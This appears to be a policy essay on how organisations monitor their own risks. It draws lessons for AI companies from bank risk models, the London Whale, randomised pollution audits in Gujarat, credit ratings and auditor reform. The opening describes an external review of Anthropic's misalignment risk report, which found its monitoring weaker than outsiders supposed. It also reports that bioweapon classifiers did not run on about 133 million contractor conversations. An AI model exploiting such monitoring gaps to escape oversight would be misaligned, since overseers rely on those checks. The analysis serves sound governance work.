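Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It called the risk in high-stakes settings "very low but not negligible" in February and low in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, working only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

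This reasoning is less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

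Anthropic itself disclosed the most concrete failure. It uses classifiers, automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with the models (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

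The gap was already nine months old when Anthropic published its February report. The report listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and also rated the risk from them "very low but not negligible". After finding the gap, Anthropic revised that assessment for the worse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The number of unfiltered conversations does not show how many, if any, were dangerous.

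Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem, because a classifier can perform excellently on every conversation it checks while others never reach it. The simpler check of comparing the total number of conversations with the number the classifiers examined might have worked, because the two totals would have differed by millions. Bookkeepers routinely compare two independent records in this way.

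No one at Anthropic seems to have benefited from the gap, so it looks more like an oversight than metric capture. Reviewers who read only the company's account of its safeguards would have had little chance of finding it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, and he thinks somewhat better of the company for it, provided it has not silently left out the worst.

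## Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have calculated their own risk for regulators since the 1990s. Their estimates are easier to check than Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up. If a bank predicts that it will rarely lose more than $100 million in a day, its trading results will eventually show whether it was right. Researchers have used these results to test whether banks report less risk when doing so saves them money.

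### Value at risk and bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators require more of it from banks that take more risk. Shareholders often prefer less, because the same profit on less capital gives them a higher return.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the most common measure of trading risk. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100.

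One way to calculate VaR is to apply each of the last 500 trading days' market movements to today's holdings and rank the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR. The bank chooses how many days to include, and a calm period gives a lower figure than one that includes a crash. VaR also doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the one day in a hundred when losses exceed it. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* adds that VaR ignores liquidity risk, the danger that a bank can't sell a large holding without driving down the price.

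Regulators had good reasons to let banks use their own models. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators adopt, issued the first international capital rules in 1988. These required as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one, which gave banks a reason to prefer the shaky one for its higher interest rate. The Committee allowed internal models for trading risk in 1996 and for loans in the following decade. The aim was to make capital requirements respond to the risk of a bank's assets, according to *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022). Another reason was that outsiders can't observe a large bank's risks at reasonable cost, according to *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017).

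To discourage banks from reporting too little risk, regulators count exceptions, days when a bank loses more than its VaR. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement for trading was its ten-day VaR multiplied by three. The multiplier rose if the bank had five or more exceptions in a year, and reached four at ten.

This penalty may not deter a bank from underreporting its risk. A bank with a true ten-day VaR of $100 million needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $75 million, it needs only $225 million, and if regulators later impose the highest multiplier, it needs $300 million, the same as an honest bank. Regulators can also make the bank fix its model, which is expensive, but by then the bank may have had a year of lower capital requirements, and nobody may notice the underreporting if markets stay calm.

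A bank can also avoid recording exceptions by changing what it counts as a loss. If its holdings lose $110 million on a day when it earns $15 million in fees, it can count the fees and record a loss of $95 million and no exception.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of them, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the net face value of the CIO's credit derivatives grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

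In mid-January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the CIO was pressing for approval of a new VaR model it had developed itself. When the bank began using this model on 27 January, the unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

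The CIO's analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's own task force found in its 2013 report that the new model's developer had never built a VaR model before, had asked for more support without getting enough, and reported to the trader who had requested the model.

JPMorgan had a separate group that reviewed models. Its reviewers noticed that staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand, but approved the model anyway, with a plan for the CIO to automate the process later. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook such flaws.

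Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that one of the spreadsheets contained a formula error that lowered the VaR. To measure how much a price had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, and the faulty one gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force could not determine how much of the fall in VaR the error caused, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument.

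In April JPMorgan reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. It did not disclose until 10 May that it had changed the model, according to GlobalCapital. By then it had gone back to the old model, which put the average at $129 million. Investors who read the April figure could not have known that the old model would have nearly doubled it. The bank later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had not needed to disclose the change sooner, because it had reversed this "interim change" before filing its quarterly report (Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*).

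The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The change of model doesn't account for all of that loss. On 10 April alone, the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly three times even the old model's average VaR. There were also warnings besides VaR. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's various risk limits between January and April, and criticised the bank's federal regulator, whose examiners monitored JPMorgan closely, for failing to follow up on them. But ending the VaR breach removed one of the clearest reasons for executives to make the traders reduce their positions, and the traders went on to enlarge them.

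The traders also helped value their own positions. As losses mounted, they began to pick prices from the favourable end of the range dealers quoted, and JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. So the unit influenced both the forecast and the record of its losses. A product team would be in a similar position if it chose the detector for harmful conversations and also decided which flagged conversations counted as harmful.

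JPMorgan replaced the responsible managers in the CIO and recovered pay from those most directly involved, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The board cut Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. A committee of directors also recommended that the board's risk committee approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and have a say in the officer's pay. Both changes would make the officer less dependent on the chief executive.

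### Under-reporting at many banks

One bank's scandal can't show whether banks in general distort their models. Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exceptions from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Their main sample had 497 observations, each covering one bank for one quarter. An accurate 99% VaR should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days.

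| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole sample | 0.54 |

The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when people most needed to know it. Anyone who judged the models by their 12-year average would have missed this, because over the whole period the estimates look accurate, even slightly cautious.

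The crisis surprised almost everyone, so the figures for 2007–2009 don't prove that banks were manipulating anything. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had more exceptions, and when. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) below its usual level at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. That increase is more than twice the average number of exceptions in the sample. The calculation allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

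The pattern fits the incentives, since a bank short of capital gains most from a lower requirement. Selling new shares is expensive when investors are worried about the bank. The effect was also stronger after a bank's share price had done badly, and at banks where trading made up more of the business. Taking more risk wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, because a riskier bank should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

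Begley and colleagues tested a more innocent explanation, that some banks may have been less prepared for the crisis, so their capital fell and their models failed at the same time. They compared banks just below five exceptions in the past year with banks just above. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, while a bank with five already faces much of that penalty. Model quality shouldn't change abruptly between four and five exceptions, but banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

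This is good evidence that incentives affected the figures, though it probably rests on few cases, because the average bank had only about two exceptions a year. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR followed recent market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which suggests that staff used their freedom to choose volatility assumptions. The evidence doesn't show whether they did so cynically or honestly thought that recent turbulence was unusual.

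Behn and colleagues found similar behaviour in lending. Germany introduced model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. Banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier working paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 20 of every 1,000 borrowers to default, the true number would have been 25 to 30.

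These models also went into use shortly before the financial crisis, and a model built on data from good years will predict too few defaults in bad ones. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than other loans and carried higher interest rates, even though banks assigned them lower risk for capital purposes. The higher rates suggest that loan officers recognised a risk that the regulatory models understated, which makes it harder to blame the whole gap between predicted and actual defaults on bad luck. Big banks gained most because they could afford to build the models, and smaller competitors lost out.

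### Effective challenge

US regulators' main remedy was to have someone other than a model's developers check it. Their 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, told banks to validate each model by examining its theory and data, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. The guidance said that effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

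JPMorgan's reviewers approved the CIO's model about nine months after SR 11-7 came out. They worked outside the unit and had spotted at least one serious weakness, so formal independence and technical skill weren't enough. They apparently lacked the standing to make a powerful, impatient unit wait. An AI company could easily reproduce this problem by giving a safety team the right to review a product team's metrics but no practical power to delay a launch.

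It is hard to establish whether validation reduces under-reporting. Exceptions in Begley and colleagues' sample were rare after 2010, but they were even rarer before 2007, when SR 11-7 didn't exist. Many of the banks were also outside the United States. Calm markets explain the low numbers at least as well as validation does. Validation probably catches many ordinary mistakes that never become public, so outsiders can't count them.

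On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, along with related guidance on models for credit scoring and detecting money laundering (Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026)). The Federal Reserve said the change reflected 15 years of experience and would let banks match their controls to their size and the risks of their models.

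The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence". The consultancy Management Solutions, in its *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, reads the new text as putting more weight on the quality of a review than on strict organisational independence. That emphasis has some merit, because a distant reviewer who doesn't understand a model will miss its faults. But a bank could also use it to justify keeping reviewers close to the people whose work they review.

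Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). A bank that uses a chatbot to advise borrowers therefore has to work out much of how to validate it for itself, without the federal guidance that covers statistical models for approving loans.

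### The output floor

The Basel Committee added a cruder remedy in 2017, called the output floor. A bank calculates its risk twice, once with its own models and once with a standard formula that regulators wrote. If its own models give a result below 72.5% of the standard result, the bank must use the 72.5% figure instead.

For example, a bank might have $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) under the standard formula, but $50 billion under its own models. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of this total, it would need $8 billion under the standard formula and $4 billion under its own models. The floor raises the bank's own total to $72.5 billion, so it needs $5.8 billion.

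The floor works even if nobody can tell which models understate risk, because a bank that has reached 72.5% gains nothing by making its models more optimistic. Above that level, the incentive remains. A bank that would honestly report $90 billion can still report $73 billion without reaching the floor, so models still need validation in that range.

When the floor applies to a bank whose loans are safer than the formula assumes, the bank needs the same capital for its safest loans as for riskier ones in the same category, so it has a reason to switch to the riskier ones. When the Basel Committee proposed restricting credit models, a JPMorgan regulatory expert warned that standard formulas would also push banks into the same assets, according to *Internal model cull to create ‘perverse incentives’*. JPMorgan had an interest in keeping its models, but the concern is legitimate, since banks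 that hold the same assets can get into trouble at the same time.

It is too early to know how well the floor works in a crisis. The European Union began phasing it in at 50% in 2025 and scheduled the full 72.5% for 2030. US law goes further and has, since 2010, required the largest banks to meet the standard requirement in full, whatever their models calculate. Federal agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

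A floor also requires a standard formula that the bank doesn't control. Regulators could write one because they had decades of records on defaults and market prices. They have no comparable records of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, so they would have no obvious figure to take 72.5% of.

In a later review of the evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of its total assets without adjusting for risk. A bank can't lower that requirement by changing its VaR model. But a leverage ratio treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling shop alike, so a bank subject to no other rule would again have a reason to prefer the loan.

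## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

Regulators who don't trust a company's own figures can require it to hire an outside auditor. The auditor isn't selling the company's product, but it still has a reason to be lenient. The company can replace an auditor who reports bad news, and other companies may prefer one known for leniency. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

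### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same factory and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But each factory still chose and paid its auditor.

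*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking the readings they reported.

In the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, 473 factories had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010.

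| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lot |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None announced to auditors | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the colleges' |

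Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some factories under the usual system. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing figures low enough to pass without attracting attention.

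Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the limits, while the colleges found that 56% were. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about five.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Compared with their own reports under the old system, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. More honest auditors volunteering for the new system would therefore not explain the improvement.

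About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% reduction. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall effect fell by almost half, but they had reason to think those readings were genuine because they came from factories with records of violations.

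Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a factory slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

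The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together. They have weaker evidence about two of them. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the usual system after the colleges re-measured one of their clients, perhaps because they realised those factories could be re-measured too.

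The experiment does not show the separate effects of choosing auditors by lot and paying them from a pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If factories can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor chosen by lot has a reason to invent the readings.

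Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they counted only part of what factories spent on reducing pollution. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that neither its officials nor the auditors could influence which auditor a factory got. India's 2025 national rules also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that those rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine auditors' credibility. Random assignment may also work less well over time. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors.

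### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers, when the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This saved an average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. A general improvement in borrowers' finances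 would not explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the conflict of interest mattered, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Issuers that pay an agency may also tell it more about their finances, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they started charging issuers.

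Both findings could be true. A teacher who gets to know the class better might rank the students more accurately and still give them all marks that are too high. Private information probably matters most for weaker borrowers, so a rise limited to certain bonds doesn't rule out the more favourable explanation.

Later evidence is mixed too. Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reported on a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings. No countries rated A defaulted, but 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds did, as did 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid about half as much for ratings as issuers of less creditworthy debt. The pattern fits favouritism towards the highest-paying customers, but an honest agency could also have misjudged how many mortgages would fail at once.

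Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two teams within one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An agency could therefore publish ratings that were less accurate than its own monitoring team's judgements.

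In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three rating agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Ratings evidently depend on the agency as well as on who pays it. Sam Bonsall, who co-wrote another study defending the issuer-pays model, told Penn State that agencies act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain". That is plausible where defaults eventually expose a bad rating. Reputation would be a weaker safeguard when someone assesses a chatbot, because many of its harms may never come to light.

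### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

US law has required listed companies to pay outside auditors to check their accounts since the 1930s. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, such as consulting. An auditor who upset a client could therefore lose much more than the audit fee.

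In June 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed banning auditors from selling many of these services to audit clients. The accounting firms lobbied against the plan, and 46 members of Congress questioned it. Kenneth Lay, chairman of the energy company Enron, sent the SEC a letter supporting letting Arthur Andersen both audit and advise the company. David Duncan, Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron, had written it. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each type of work.

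Enron collapsed after it cut its previously reported profits by $650 million. Andersen's leaders had overruled recommendations on Enron from the firm's internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group. Like the reviewers at JPMorgan, the group's members had the expertise to object but lacked the power to enforce their recommendations.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, US auditors had generally regulated themselves (Schoon, 2014, *Shining a Light on the Auditors*). The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects accounting firms and can punish them. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to audit clients, and required the lead partner on each audit to be replaced after five years. It made each listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for appointing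 the auditor, and required the committee to consist of outside directors.

Moore and colleagues thought these changes improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself. The ban left out tax services, and the PCAOB could grant exemptions. The partner had to rotate but the accounting firm could stay, so a new partner would still face pressure to keep the client. Three former SEC chairmen had supported rotating the whole firm, and Moore and Bazerman (2012), in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, were still urging the PCAOB to require it a decade later. Opponents argue that a new firm must spend time learning the client's books and may miss more at first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that research on firm rotation is mixed.

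In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (2006), Nelson objected that this criticism overlooked how the reforms changed the behaviour of audited companies as well as auditors. For example, chief executives who must answer personally for the accounts may be less likely to press an auditor to approve something doubtful. Nelson wanted more research before any further reform. Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier.

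The PCAOB's own effect on audits is difficult to measure, because Congress changed the penalties for executives, the rules for auditors and the make-up of audit committees at the same time. The repeat measurements in Gujarat are more direct evidence that inspection can make auditors more accurate. But the colleges could sample the same chimney within days, while a financial inspector often has to decide whether an auditor's judgement was reasonable. The reforms were also expensive. Companies expected to spend about $5.8 billion in 2005 on a single section of the act, which required managers and auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls.

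Researchers disagree about whether the consulting fees that prompted much of the reform had biased auditors. Moore and colleagues cite three studies suggesting that high fees did and six that cast doubt on it. A weak link between consulting fees and audit quality would not show that auditors are independent, because the fear of losing the audit fee could be enough to bias them. A study comparing clients who buy consulting with those who do not might then find little difference, even if both groups' audits were biased.

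### Bias that auditors don't notice

Accounting firms told the SEC in 2000 that no one had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answered that this was like asking for proof that smoking caused one particular patient's lung cancer. They also thought the SEC was wrong to look for an incriminating email, because they believe most auditors who favour a client do so without realising it and so have nothing to confess.

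"Moral seduction" is a hypothesis about how scandals such as Enron begin, in which an auditor's sincere bias can turn into deliberate fraud. The process might develop over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together.

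Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of the argument on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that an outside investor had. The company group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor group.

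The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". Still, even an imaginary client affected their decisions. The evidence is limited, however, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when the auditors gave their own valuations, and a hypothetical case carries no risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

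A second experiment tested whether people could set aside a bias when they were paid to. Pairs of buyers and sellers negotiated over a company, each with an agent to advise them. The agents then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

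How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee took their client's side, as did agents who earned more from a favourable price or hoped for future business. But the experiment divided only 56 agents among six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. In a third experiment, all agents earned a fixed fee and were still biased, even if they had never met their clients.

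These results suggest that a fixed fee may not make an auditor impartial if the auditor still sees the company as a client. In Gujarat, auditors received a fixed fee, but the factories also did not choose them. The experiments behind these results, however, used students and other volunteers, bonuses of a few dollars, and agents whose job was to help one side. An auditor's job is to be neutral, and professional training may help somewhat with that.

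The Gujarat findings also suggest that unconscious bias is not the whole explanation. Auditors who report readings they never took know what they are doing, and their reports became much more accurate when their incentives changed. The same reforms may not work as well on auditors who believe their biased judgements are fair.

Moore and colleagues would go further than Sarbanes-Oxley. They want companies to hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and then switch to another firm. Auditors would sell no other services and could not take jobs with clients. They would also make their own assessment of the accounts before approving the company's, because people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. However, in the experiment with professional auditors, asking them for their own valuation first made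 no significant difference.

Another proposal, which Moore and colleagues credit to the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, would replace compulsory audits with compulsory insurance against misleading accounts. The insurer would choose the auditor and would have to pay if the accounts proved wrong, so it would benefit from an accurate audit. Investors could also treat a high premium as a warning. The proposal depends on whether the insurer can estimate the likely losses, which is easier for company accounts than for a new kind of product.

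### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

Disclosure is popular partly because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to change their contracts. The SEC first tried it for auditors in 1978, requiring companies to disclose other services they bought from their auditors once the fees reached 3% of the audit fee. It dropped the rule in 1982 because it thought the disclosures were of too little use to investors. A disclosure rule introduced in 2000 did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

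Investors can know that an auditor has a conflict of interest without knowing how much it has distorted the accounts. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million and discloses that it paid its auditor $5 million for consulting. The true profit might be $100 million or $60 million, and investors can't tell which from the disclosure. If the bias is unconscious, the auditor can't correct for it either. Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which advice influenced people who knew it was meant to manipulate them and tried to resist.

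Disclosure could even make the advice worse. Moore and colleagues cite research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) suggesting that professionals may be more willing to give biased advice when the recipient knows about their conflict. If advisers exaggerate more and recipients discount the advice only slightly, recipients are worse off than they would be without the disclosure.

Conflicts are still worth disclosing. Fee disclosures help researchers study auditors and give shareholders and regulators grounds to demand a different auditor. Disclosure works better when someone can act on it. If the cleaning company's dashboard noted that the product team chose the metric, customers still would not know whether the real rate of harmful advice was 0.1% or 0.5%, but a regulator might ask for the transcripts.

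### How strong the evidence is for each safeguard

The safeguards that reformers most often propose have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Safeguard | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | The package caused more accurate reports and less pollution |
| Pay for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution when the bonus began | Probably helped, but the timing was not random |
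| Having someone other than the audited company hire the auditor | Randomised experiment with hypothetical cases | Caused a modest fall in approvals |
| Having investors pay instead of issuers | S&P's change in 1974 and comparisons between agencies | Issuers' payments probably raised ratings, with a disputed effect on accuracy |
| Banning consulting for audit clients | Conflicting studies of fees | Rests mainly on reasoning about incentives |
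| Rotating audit firms | Mixed studies | Uncertain |
| Disclosing conflicts | Laboratory research on advice | Not enough alone, and could backfire |

This evidence all comes from outside AI, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. The analogy is closest where an assessor can repeat a measurement. A second assessor could draw a fresh sample of the cleaning company's transcripts and label them without seeing the first assessor's results, much as the colleges returned to the same factories. If their results differed widely, the company or a regulator could investigate before trusting either figure.

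The Gujarat audit reforms are a weaker guide where experts disagree about what to measure or whether a risk is acceptable. Colleges could re-measure a factory's pollution to check an auditor's report, but there is no similar way to check an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on making AI auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, but an auditor with secure funding could still adopt the company's own definition of harm. The Gujarat reforms also relied on a regulator that could shut a factory down. Without a similar threat, an AI company could ignore an accurate report.

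## Dividing the duties inside a company

A company can fix part of the problem without an outside auditor by dividing duties among its own staff. Suppose the cleaning company is about to release a new version of its chatbot. It has a product team and a three-person safety team whose leader reports to the chief executive. Nobody seems to have tested a complete division of monitoring duties between two such teams, but past failures suggest how to divide them.

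### Who should hold each of the seven duties

The product team should propose metrics, since it knows the chatbot best. The safety team should choose among them, after asking what harm each one would fail to record. That question might have exposed the fault in the coffee-ordering chatbot's automatic gate, which passed conversations with the wrong items in the cart. Engineers can keep any other metrics for finding bugs, as long as nobody presents them as evidence of safety.

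An executive who is accountable for injuries but not for the launch should set the threshold, because a product team that sets its own can place it just beyond the score its product already gets. The product team should estimate the delays and refused questions that each possible threshold would cause.

Product engineers should keep running the logs, since they need them to fix faults. But the safety team should have its own access to the raw records and draw its own random sample. It should also compare the number of conversations in the logs with an independent count, such as the one on the AI model supplier's bill, to catch any conversations that bypass monitoring, as Anthropic's contractor chats did.

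The safety team should label the sample and compute the harm rate without knowing which version of the chatbot gave each answer. Product engineers will spot some labelling mistakes and need a way to appeal, but appeals can bias the figure downward. Suppose a sample contains 20 harmful conversations. Reviewers find 16 of them and wrongly label 10 harmless ones as harmful, so they report 26. If the product team wins appeals on all 10 false alarms and nobody looks for the four missed conversations, the total falls to 16, four below the true count. A second reviewer should also recheck some of the conversations the first labelled harmless, starting with the hardest to judge.

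The product and safety teams should each write an explanation of the result before seeing the other's. If the rate doubles in April, a product engineer may know that the chatbot's search system changed that month, while the safety team has less reason to accept a harmless seasonal explanation. An executive who reads both explanations can see where they disagree.

The product team should be free to restrict the chatbot or switch it off at any time. Keeping it running above the threshold should require written approval from the chief executive. This would make it harder for a team to ignore known faults.

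The safety team should send each result to the head of product, the chief executive and the board at the same time, so that nobody can make a bad figure look better before the chief executive and the board see it. The product team can propose changes to the rules but should not approve them.

A company with four employees can't do all of this. It could still pay an outsider to spend a few hours a month drawing and labeling a sample, and it could send that person the threshold before launch.

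### A monitoring plan written before launch

Suppose 50,000 of the chatbot's million monthly conversations are about using, mixing or storing products, and these include all 1,000 harmful ones. The harm rate is then 0.1% across all conversations, but 2% across those about product use.

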